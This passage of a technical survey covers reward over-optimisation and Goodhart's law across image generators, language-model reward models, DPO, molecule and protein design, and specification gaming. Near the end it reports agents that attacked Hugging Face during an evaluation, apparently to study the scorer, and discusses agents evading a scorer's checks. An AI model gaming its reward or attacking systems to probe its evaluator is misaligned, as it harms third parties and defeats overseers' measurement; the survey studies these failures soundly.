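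Each of these biases follows from what the reward measures. All four versions also produced structural artefacts, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body that merged into a bear's head. None of the rewards reliably measures whether the parts of an object fit together, so training does little to keep them intact. The fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues relied on a similar weakness in classifiers.

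To test the scores directly, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of generated images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but people had judged that only one contained artefacts. The table shows how often each score ranked the clean image higher. The last row is for the detector that the researchers later built.

| Score | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
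| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS rated the clean image above the flawed one only slightly more often than chance, and the aesthetic score was higher for the flawed image more often than for the clean one. Each of the two text-match scores was usually the same for both images, because a badly drawn handbag can still count as a handbag. For one pair showing a handbag to the left of a toaster, HPS was 0.23 for the clean image and 0.29 for the flawed one, and ORM was 0.60 and 1.0 respectively.

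### Building and using an artefact detector

ArtifactReward, the detector, is an existing model with a better question. Hong and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an open language model that can read images, and asked whether a picture contained unrealistic artefacts. The score is the probability of "no" relative to "yes":

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

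The model's weights stayed fixed while an automatic procedure improved the wording of the question. In each round, the procedure collected pictures the model misjudged when given the current question, had a language model analyse the mistakes and write new versions, and kept the versions that produced the closest match to the human labels. About 200 labelled examples were enough for this. One optimised question lists irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

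The detector's accuracy on the pairs was 0.80, counting each tie as half a correct answer. The best existing score in the comparison, ImageReward, reached 0.68. The 0.80 is optimistic if the same pictures were used for tuning and testing, and with only 202 pairs the sampling error is about five percentage points either way. The detector also rated the flawed image as better in 39 pairs, so a generator could exploit its errors too.

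The researchers then added the detector's score to each reward and trained the generators again. WISE, a benchmark in which OpenAI's GPT-4o rates the pictures, gave these results for realism. The two sizes of Janus-Pro have 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Training reward | 1B, alone | 1B, with detector | 7B, alone | 7B, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.3550 | – | 0.5470 | – |
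| HPS | 0.4515 | 0.5760 | 0.4745 | 0.6605 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.4100 | 0.5550 | 0.5170 | 0.6295 |
| ORM | 0.4750 | 0.5600 | 0.5800 | 0.6355 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.4805 | 0.5765 | 0.5697 | 0.6470 |

The detector raised realism in every case tested. Under HPS, it lowered the smaller model's aesthetic rating from 0.6115 to 0.5470, which the researchers attribute to less exaggerated colour.

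The columns without the detector do not show a consistent decline in realism. In the smaller model, every reward raised realism above the original, even though the pictures contained obvious artefacts. In the larger model, HPS and Grounding DINO lowered it. Perhaps the smaller model's pictures were so poor at first that almost any training helped, or perhaps GPT-4o overlooked many of the artefacts. The ratings alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

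### Flattening the reward

Several recent methods keep the learned score and change how training uses it. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* treats an artefact with a high score as an adversarial example, which tends to lose its score when the picture changes slightly. The method therefore rewards the lowest score in a small neighbourhood of the image:

$$\tilde r(x) = \min_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} r(x + \delta) \approx r\!\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\|\nabla r(x)\|}\right)$$

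The approximation takes one step of length $\rho$ in the direction that lowers the score fastest. Suppose this step lowers an artefact's score from 0.36 to 0.24 and a good picture's score from 0.33 to 0.32. The artefact then has a higher original reward than the good picture but a lower flattened reward. The method applies the same idea to the generator's weights, computing each update at nearby weights where the score is lower.

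In a run that trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS, the score's average drop under such a step correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. This fits the explanation, but quantities that drift in opposite directions during a single run will correlate whether or not one causes the other.

The next table gives results for two backpropagation methods on DrawBench, a standard set of prompts. AlignProp resembles DRaFT but backpropagates through a random number of denoising steps. All the trained versions used HPS as the reward.

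| Version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | HPS | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.02 | 21.02 | −0.147 |
| DRaFT | 25.59 | 20.96 | −0.062 |
| DRaFT, flattened reward | 26.67 | 21.12 | 0.035 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 | 20.98 | −0.033 |
| AlignProp, flattened reward | 29.59 | 21.51 | 0.268 |

Ordinary training raised HPS but slightly lowered PickScore. Flattening raised all three scores, including HPS, so it did more than hold training back. Its effect on drift, measured by the Fréchet inception distance between pictures from the original and trained models, was less consistent. Flattening reduced this distance from 76.36 to 48.70 for ReFL but increased it from 88.82 to 92.92 for DRTune, another backpropagation method.

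### Scoring a prediction at every step

The soft Q-function method from Kang and colleagues combines the score's gradient with a KL penalty at each denoising step. In their setting, the soft Q-function measures how promising a partly denoised image $x_{t-1}$ is:

$$Q = a \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x_0)/a} \,\big|\, x_{t-1}\big]$$

The average is over the finished images $x_0$ that the prior could produce from $x_{t-1}$, and $a$ is the penalty strength. Since computing this average would take many samples, the method predicts one finished image and uses its score instead. It then backpropagates through that prediction and a single denoising step rather than the full chain.

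Predictions from very noisy images are unreliable. Kang and colleagues therefore make these predictions with a consistency model, a network trained to turn a noisy image directly into a clean one, and give early steps less weight. With a discount of 0.9 per step, for example, the first of 50 steps would have about 0.6% of the weight of the last. A memory of earlier samples helps preserve variety.

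In one test, the generator could query the aesthetic score only a limited number of times and otherwise had to learn from an approximation of it. The soft Q-function method reached an aesthetic score of 7.87 with an ImageReward of 1.14. SEIKO, which backpropagates through the denoising chain and has a KL penalty, reached 7.80 with an ImageReward of −1.69. Its images were also much less diverse (0.24 against 0.53). Judged on aesthetic score alone, the two generators would have seemed about equally good.

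Removing the discount eventually gave a higher aesthetic score but worse text match and diversity. Removing the memory had a smaller effect. It raised the aesthetic score from 7.87 to 8.06 and lowered diversity from 0.58 to 0.56. Part of the method's benefit therefore comes from accepting a lower reward.

### Changing only the starting noise

In *Noise Hypernetworks*, Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025) keep the weights of a fast pretrained generator fixed and train an added network to adjust the random noise the generator starts from, so that its images score higher. A penalty on the size of the adjustment keeps the noise close to the kind the generator was trained on.

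If the generator is a fixed function $g$, and $z$ and $z'$ are the original and adjusted noise, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(g(z') \,\|\, g(z)) \le \mathrm{KL}(z' \,\|\, z)$$

because applying the same function to two distributions cannot make them easier to tell apart. Limiting the change in the noise therefore also limits the change in the images. As in *Conditioning GAN Without Training Dataset*, training can only choose among pictures that the generator already makes. Some of those may still be flawed pictures that the reward overrates.

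### Judging the results

Most of these studies look for artefacts with a second learned score. For instance, they evaluate a generator trained on HPS with PickScore and ImageReward. Researchers measure diversity by the average distance between pairs of images, again in the features of a pretrained network. Fréchet inception distance compares collections of images through the features of an image classifier, so it is also insensitive to some changes in the images.

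A second score can miss the same defects as the first. If two scores use the same encoder, a change that the encoder does not register affects neither score. HPS and PickScore are both fine-tuned from CLIP, so their encoders differ but probably share some weaknesses. Scores with different encoders can also miss the same defects if their training data include few human comparisons between clean and flawed versions of a picture. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* acknowledges that checking one score with others makes sense only if their weaknesses differ.

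A fall in the second score is therefore more informative than a rise. SEIKO's ImageReward score of −1.69 is good evidence that its pictures no longer matched their prompts. A high ImageReward score is weaker evidence that pictures are free of artefacts, because ImageReward gave the flawed image the higher score in 62 of the 202 test pairs.

Human judges avoid the problem of shared encoders, but the human evidence so far is limited. The study of the sharpness-aware method had 17 evaluators, too few for a definitive conclusion according to the paper. People labelled the test pairs for the artefact detector, but GPT-4o and two other language models rated the retrained generators on the benchmark.

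## Proxy score against true score: how the gap grows

A developer who can score the intended goal separately can plot that score against the proxy reward to find the point where further optimisation stops helping. Such a plot needs so many judgements that paying people for them would be too expensive, so researchers usually use a second model instead and treat its scores as the truth.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set up the standard version of this experiment for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human raters. A language model generated pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised the language model's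 answers for a proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

The design leaves out one source of error, the difference between the answers raters prefer and the answers people actually want. Gao and colleagues also warn that the results may not transfer to human raters, because reward models tend to resemble one another.

### Choosing the best of n answers

The simplest way to optimise for a score is best-of-$n$ selection. The language model writes $n$ answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The model's weights stay fixed, but the kept answers follow a different distribution from its ordinary answers.

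To find the KL divergence between the two distributions, rank all possible answers by proxy score and let $u$ be the share that score lower than a given answer. For an ordinary answer, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ answers, $u$ has density $n u^{n-1}$, and the average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$. The divergence is therefore

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log (n u^{n-1})\big] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

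Choosing the best of 10 answers gives a divergence of 1.4, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives only 10.

Gao and colleagues also trained the language model by reinforcement learning, in most runs without a KL penalty. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and let the initial model's average gold score be zero. The gold scores then followed two different curves:

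$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(A - B d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(A - B \log d)$$

The constants $A$ and $B$ have different values for each method and each proxy. $A$ sets the early gain, and $B$ sets how quickly further optimisation reverses it. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial, not from a theory. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still fitted well when they tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold very close to $d = 0$, where its slope becomes infinite.

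Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-$n$, the slope is $A - 2Bd$, so the peak is at $d = A/2B$ and its height is $A^2/4B$. (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives the distance, $A/2B$, as the highest score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is $A - B\log d - B$, so the peak is at $d = e^{A/B - 1}$ and its height is $B$ times that distance.

Suppose that $A = 1$ and $B = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$, and that the proxy score rises by 1.25 for each unit of $d$. This linear rise is a simplification, since Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

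| Answers to choose from, $n$ | KL divergence | $d$ | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 1.48 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 3.04 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 3.95 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 |

The gap between the two scores grows from 0.65 to 5. The gold score hardly changes between 147 and 1,000 answers, so a developer who goes slightly past its peak loses little. But the proxy score rises throughout the table, so the developer can't tell from it where the gold score peaks.

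With $A = 1$ and $B = 0.4$, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at a gold score of about 1.8, where $d = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$ and the KL divergence is about 20. In the experiments, too, reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-$n$, both to reach its peak and to decline from it. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing how hard different methods optimise.

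### Larger proxies, more data and a KL penalty

Larger proxies were harder to over-optimise. For both methods, $B$ fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the proxy's parameter count grew. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $A$ fitted proxies of every size.

Training on more comparisons also raised the gold score and narrowed the gap, although $A$ and $B$ followed less regular trends. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of all sizes did little better than chance on held-out pairs. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones did not.

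The size of the language model mattered less. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence without improving the gold score, which widened the gap. The penalty otherwise acted like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues note that these findings may depend on their training settings. The CIFAR-10 results of Venkatraman and colleagues, whose penalised generators produced much better images than the unpenalised one, may still be consistent with these findings, because stopping early can help a great deal if training would otherwise continue well past the peak.

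They also used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the proxy on fresh labels during training. Suppose that $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, that $A$ and $B$ stay the same, and that the gains add up. The final gold score is then

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(A - B\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(A - B\log d + B\log k)$$

Retraining therefore adds $B d \log k$ to the peak score. In the example above, four rounds would add about 2.5 to the peak of 1.8. This is only a calculation, and it must fail for large $k$, because the formula does not hold over very short distances.

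### A law for the amount of data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the rule for data that the earlier work lacked. They propose that the highest achievable gain in gold score grows as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the largest KL divergence that the developer allows.

The rule comes from a simplified model in which every possible answer has an independent gold score, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability $q$. The initial language model chooses among the suitable answers without knowing their scores, and the optimised one can use the comparisons. Its average gain then satisfies

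$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2qM)\}}$$

The proof limits the gain in two ways. First, a divergence of $K$ limits it to $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for any positive number $t$, and the best choice of $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Second, the amount of data limits the gain, because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2qM$ suit a given prompt, and the best of $N$ normally distributed scores exceeds their mean by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ on average. Aouad and colleagues also construct comparison sets for which the optimised model comes within a constant factor of the combined limit.

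Suppose $\sigma = 1$, $q = 0.01$ and $M = 300{,}000$. The data limit the gain to about 4.2, and a divergence above 8.7 cannot raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.7. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should increase the permitted divergence in line with $\log M$.

The experiment testing the rule used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. It varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and measured the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ could reach for each proxy. For the smallest proxy, the proposed rule, $\sqrt{\log M}$, explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Gains therefore grow very slowly with data, but the exact formula is less certain. For the same proxy, $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and it explained slightly more than the proposed rule when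 the labels were noisy. The proposed rule did significantly better for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels.

The theory gives a limit that levels off as $K$ grows, so the fall in gold score after the peak doesn't follow from it. The theory also treats the scores of different answers as independent, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. But all the test prompts were new, so the proxies could succeed only by generalising. The good fit is therefore better evidence that the formula describes the results than that the model behind it is correct. The experiments also didn't train a language model by reinforcement learning. They used best-of-$n$ and a method that reweighted answers the initial model had already written.

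### The same curve without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the tilted distribution, $p(x) = \text{prior}(x)\,e^{r(x)/a}/Z$, and solves for the reward:

$$r(x) = a\log\frac{p(x)}{\text{prior}(x)} + a\log Z$$

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so $\log Z$ cancels when both answers have the same prompt. DPO can therefore minimise the usual loss on comparisons by adjusting the language model $p$ directly.

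In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using seven penalty strengths. In place of human judges, GPT-4 compared each summary with a human-written one.

As the KL divergence grew, the models' win rate first rose and then fell. With weak penalties, performance often peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model got worse almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. A quadratic in $d$, the form of their best-of-$n$ formula, fitted about as well, so the results don't establish which curve is right.

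DPO doesn't use a reward model to score new samples, so it cannot find a flaw by trying answers and reinforcing those that score well. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that the decline may have a different cause than in reinforcement learning. The DPO loss depends only on the answers in the data, so it leaves much of the model's behaviour undetermined. The cross-entropy loss likewise leaves a classifier's output on static undetermined.

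### What a falling curve reveals about the cause

If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold score on average. The gap therefore grows while the gold score keeps rising. A fall in the gold score requires a different kind of error, such as heavy-tailed errors or errors concentrated on particular kinds of answer.

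Gao and colleagues expect the fall in true score to come mainly from answers unlike the proxy's training data. For instance, longer answers may nearly always be better in that data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. They did not test this explanation separately, and errors on answers similar to the training data could produce the same curve.

Suppose the proxy scores most answers correctly, and these scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One answer in 1,000 is fluent but false, and the proxy scores it at 5 while the gold model scores it at −1. With best-of-10 selection, the false answers rarely appear, and the average gold score of the selected answer is about 1.5. The average rises to 2.2 for the best of 100, then falls to 0.6 for the best of 1,000 and about −1 for the best of 10,000. Strings of random symbols with the same frequency and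 scores would produce the same averages, so the curve alone is not enough to identify which kind of error caused it.

In an example from Gao and colleagues, a proxy with only 12 million parameters made errors on ordinary text. It scored answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold score was 0.48. Among 100, the top answer was a sentence about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. That sentence made no sense as an answer, but it was normal English from a language model that had not been trained on the proxy's scores. Among 30,000, the top answer was about a pothole. The gold model gave it 0.55, more than it gave the sponge, so the gold model makes mistakes too.

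Best-of-$n$ can choose only from the initial model's answers, and the proxy was trained on answers from such a model. Rare errors on familiar kinds of text may therefore explain more of the decline in true score under best-of-$n$ than Gao and colleagues' explanation suggests. Unfamiliar inputs are a more plausible cause under reinforcement learning, which can move the model towards text it would hardly ever have written before.

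### Molecules and a second classifier

In drug design, the proxy is often a classifier that predicts whether a molecule is active against a chosen protein. *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (Renz et al., 2019) examines how generators exploit such classifiers. *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) repeats the earlier experiment and disputes its interpretation.

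Renz and colleagues split a set of tested molecules in half and trained three random forests, which are classifiers made of many decision trees. A molecule's score is the share of trees that classify it as active. The first forest was trained on one half and supplied the reward. The second was trained on the same half with a different random seed, and the third was trained on the other half. The second and third forests provided control scores, which the generators never optimised.

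The reward rose during optimisation on all three protein targets, while the control scores lagged well behind and sometimes fell. This happened with a genetic algorithm, a neural network that generates molecules as text, and a search through another network's internal representation. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting quirks of the first forest and its training data. They suggested stopping optimisation when the control scores stop rising.

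Langevin and colleagues tested whether the forests already disagreed on ordinary molecules that had not been optimised. They set aside 10% of each dataset before training the forests, and enlarged this sample with close chemical variants. Among the held-out molecules with the highest reward, the reward and the score from the other half's forest differed by about 0.3 on average. For one target, EGFR, these molecules had rewards between 0.5 and 0.6 but control scores below 0.2.

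The researchers then used the held-out molecules to predict how the control scores would change as the reward rose. The control scores never fell below the predicted range, so the disagreement between the two scores on ordinary molecules was enough to explain the gap. The datasets were small, with 667 to 842 molecules and as few as 40 active ones. A forest trained on half of so few examples can easily overrate particular molecules, and a generator that maximises the forest's score will select those.

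In a second test, Langevin and colleagues prepared two tasks on which the forests agreed about ordinary molecules, and the large gap did not reappear. Better agreement may not be the only reason, because they also started the generators from the held-out molecules instead of a broad chemical database. They acknowledge that their results do not rule out exploitation.

Even when all three scores agreed, some generated molecules were chemically implausible, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings, for example, or long chains containing bonds between sulphur atoms. The gap between the forests may therefore come from ordinary errors, while the least plausible molecules produce no gap because every forest scores them highly.

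*Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design*, a review, lists reward hacking, the exploitation of unintended biases in a scoring function, among the main difficulties of such methods. A score can reward the wrong molecules even if it doesn't come from a classifier that is overconfident outside its training data. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) describes a single run, intended as an illustration, that optimised only a docking score, a computer program's estimate of how well a molecule fits a protein. The best-scoring molecules were greasy and rich in carbon. Such molecules tend to bind to many proteins and dissolve poorly, which makes them useless as drugs.

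### Proteins beyond the predictor's data

Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019) give a clearer example of failure far from the data in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*. They trained a neural network on only half of the input range of a one-dimensional problem. Its predictions kept rising in a region where the true value dropped towards zero, so an optimiser that relied on them would have moved into that region.

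Their main experiment concerned proteins that glow. Laboratory measurements exist for only some sequences, so they fitted a Gaussian process to real fluorescence data and treated its output as the truth. The predictors were a different type of model: a single neural network, and ensembles of 5 and 20 networks. They trained these on 5,000 sequences from the dimmest fifth of the data, so any search for bright proteins had to rely on predictions well above the training values.

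The three methods that sampled sequences without a prior reached high predicted brightness but low true brightness. Brookes and colleagues make no exception for the ensembles. Their own method, conditioning by adaptive sampling, uses a generative model of the 5,000 training sequences as a prior. It aims for the prior conditioned on $S$, the event that the property exceeds a chosen threshold. The predictor gives the probability of this event for each sequence, $P(S \mid x)$. Almost no sample from the prior is likely to reach the final threshold, so the method starts with a low one and raises it in rounds. In each round, it draws sequences from the current generator $g$ and refits the generator with each sequence weighted by

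$$\frac{\text{prior}(x)}{g(x)}\,P(S \mid x)$$

The first factor lowers the weight of sequences that the generator produces more often than the prior does, which limits drift over many rounds. This method reached the highest true brightness of the eight compared. Among the methods that sampled many sequences, it was also best at giving its highest predictions to the truly brightest sequences.

Brookes and colleagues infer from this pattern that the other methods had entered regions where the predictor was unreliable. Adding information about where the data lie narrowed the gap, which supports their inference. But the Gaussian process is also a fitted model, so its values for very unusual sequences are extrapolations.

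The choice of score also depends on whether the developer can measure the true value during the search. Yun and colleagues, who measure every batch of candidates, use the ensemble's average prediction plus a multiple of the spread between its members. This rewards disagreement, whereas the ensemble penalty discourages it. Rewarding disagreement is useful if the next measurement will correct the predictors, but dangerous if nobody will check the candidates. Maximising this score alone tends to push candidates towards the edges of the search space, so Yun and colleagues combine it with a diffusion prior.

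## How this failure differs from other kinds of reward misspecification

A proxy reward can diverge from the intended goal for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In the paper's basic model, someone has a goal $G$ but can measure only a proxy $M$, and accepts every option for which $M$ is above a threshold. Goodhart's law applies when selecting options this way breaks the statistical relationship between $M$ and $G$.

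### Regressional: noise in the score

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise. An option with a very high score is probably good, but it has probably also had lucky noise. If both parts are normally distributed and independent, Gao and colleagues give the expected true value of an option with score $m$ as

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \mathbb{E}[G] + \big(m - \mathbb{E}[M]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

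Suppose both averages are 0, the true quality of images has a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 0.25. The fraction is then 0.8, so an image with a score of 3 has an expected quality of 2.4, which is lower than its score but higher than the expected quality of any image with a lower score. Static does not fit this pattern, since its score is near the maximum and its quality is as low as possible. Independent noise can cancel the whole benefit of selection only if its distribution is unusual, as in the heavy-tailed case that Kwa and colleagues studied.

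*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest kind to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for the noise. The formula above is that correction, but it shrinks every score by the same factor, so static that scored higher than a real 3 still scores higher afterward.

### Extremal: a score used outside its range

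In extremal Goodhart, selecting for a high score leads to a region where the proxy and the goal are no longer related as they were. *Embedded Agency* relates the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. A digit classifier trained on handwriting is extrapolating when it scores static.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. With model insufficiency, the proxy is an approximation that was accurate enough on the data used to fit it. For example, if the true value is $x - 0.01x^3$ and all the data have $x$ between 0 and 1, the proxy $M = x$ is never off by more than 0.01 on those data. At $x = 20$, the proxy is 20 and the true value is −60. With a change in regime, the learned relationship is correct in the observed region, but a different one holds elsewhere. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that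 reads too low in winds above its design limit.

Overconfidence on static can involve both model insufficiency and a change in regime. The growth of a ReLU network's logits along a ray is model insufficiency. But even a perfect digit classifier can be confident about static, as follows from Bayes' rule. This is a change in regime, because the images that are most probably 3s are the ones people recognise as 3s among handwritten digits, but not among static images. A more accurate digit classifier would not help with this, so the developer needs a model of $p(x)$ or a class for images that aren't digits.

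The name "extremal" is slightly misleading here because, although the image is unusual, its score may not be, since many real digits also reach a confidence of 1. *Embedded Agency* suggests that typical outputs avoid this kind of failure and that optimising too hard leads away from them. That fits a generator that starts out producing handwriting, but among all possible images, static is typical. Under the assumptions used earlier, static also vastly outnumbers genuine 3s among images with a confidence of at least 0.99.

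Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true score in their language model experiments mainly to extremal Goodhart effects, and the slower rise before the peak to regressional ones. In their formula, retraining the reward model reduces only the extremal loss.

### Causal: acting on the score

Causal Goodhart requires an intervention that changes how the proxy and the goal are connected. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who raises students' grades by altering them, which doesn't increase what the students have learned. The intervention can also act on a shared cause. If a teacher trains general test-taking skills, scores on two tests may both rise, but a student's score on one then predicts the other less well.

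Regressional and extremal Goodhart need only selection, so a simple check is whether choosing among existing images would produce the same failure. It would for images of static, since Pearce and colleagues found noisy, high-scoring patterns by choosing among random ones, without changing any image to raise its score.

This failure is not causal, because the goal is for people to recognise the image, and recognition depends on the pixels, as the score does. The generator does break a causal chain. In the training data, a writer's intention produces the strokes and the strokes produce the score, whereas the generator sets the pixels without a writer. If the developer wanted digits that a person had written, even a perfect imitation would fail, and that failure would be causal.

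### Adversarial: another agent's goal

In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with its own goals exploits the proxy. In the standard story, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly untrue, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

John_Maxwell's *The Goodhart Game* (2019), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that adversarial examples are a weak analogy for Goodhart's law. An attacker searches for an input on which the classifier fails, whereas under Goodhart's law a system chooses an input to maximise something, and the classifier may happen to fail on it. A generator trained on confidence finds fooling images by the second kind of search, since its update rule depends on the score and not on whether the score is wrong.

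Under Manheim and Garrabrant's categories, this failure could also be classed as adversarial. In one of their variants of the cobra effect, someone ties an agent's goal to the metric, and the agent's selection then causes an extremal failure. A generator trained to maximize a classifier's confidence fits this description if it counts as an agent. But in their formula, the agent's new goal is its original goal plus the metric, and a generator with random weights has no original goal. The adversarial label would therefore add little, because the mechanism is still extremal.

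The failure would become adversarial if a person or a model chose the static because it misleads the classifier. A person might upload such images to get past a filter, or a generator with a separate goal might use its knowledge of the classifier to achieve that goal. The same image can therefore belong to either category, depending on how it was chosen. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects in their experiments because their models were not capable enough, and they warn that their curves may not hold for models that are.

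### Four cases compared

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of the roughly 60 examples they had collected, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over. The definition also covers learned rewards that generalise poorly, so it includes a generator producing static that the classifier scores as a 3.

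Suppose every cow in a classifier's training photographs stands on grass, and no other photograph contains grass. The classifier can learn to detect grass instead of cows, and a generator rewarded for "cow" then produces images of empty fields. Gao and colleagues describe a similar failure in language models as causal Goodhart. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a reward model may learn to favour length. Training then produces longer answers that are no better.

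In the computer game Coast Runners, an agent steering a boat was supposed to finish a race as fast as possible. To guide it, the developers also gave points for hitting green blocks along the track, and the agent learned to go in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Krakovna and colleagues explain that such guiding rewards can change the best strategy unless they are "potential-based", which means they add points when some measure of progress increases and subtract points when it decreases. A full circle then earns nothing, leaving aside any discount on later rewards.

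In the last case, the system investigates how its score is computed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. The attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding the evaluation's scorer, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

| | Static scored as a "3" | Fields scored as cows | Boat circling for points | Agent that studies its scorer |
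|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the score wrong? | On images unlike the data | On ordinary photographs missing from the training set | In the rule itself, during ordinary play | Wherever the scorer's checks differ from the task |
| Do the samples look normal? | No | Yes | Single moves do, the whole race doesn't | They can |
| Would more data of the same kind fix it? | No | No | No, because the rule isn't learned | Not reliably |
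| Would a prior fix it? | Mostly, if it is good and the penalty is strong enough | No | Perhaps, if it comes from human racing | Not reliably |
| Must the system model its scorer? | No | No | No | Yes |

More photographs of cows on grass would only reinforce the classifier's association between grass and cows. The developer needs photographs of empty fields and of cows on beaches. For a digit classifier that mistakes static for a digit, the missing examples are images that are not digits, and there are far too many kinds of those to collect.

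A prior most clearly separates this failure from other kinds of reward misspecification. Suppose 1% of a photograph generator's samples show cows on grass and 5% show empty fields, and a cow classifier gives both a confidence of 1 and everything else 0. Sampling from the prior multiplied by the confidence then produces empty fields five times out of six. The prior has worked correctly, because empty fields are plausible photographs.

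A KL penalty stops the boat from circling only if the penalty for each lap exceeds the reward the lap earns. If human players who have circled once would circle again one time in a hundred, a penalty of strength $a$ subtracts $a \log 100$, or about $4.6a$, for each further lap. The same kind of penalty could discourage an agent from investigating its scorer, but only while the penalty exceeds what the agent gains by investigating. Extra training examples are also less dependable against such an agent, because the agent can look for a way around any new check it learns about.

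### When a higher proxy can never hurt

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, look for proxies that are safe however training proceeds. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$. They call two rewards hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

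Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would then raise the first reward and lower the second.

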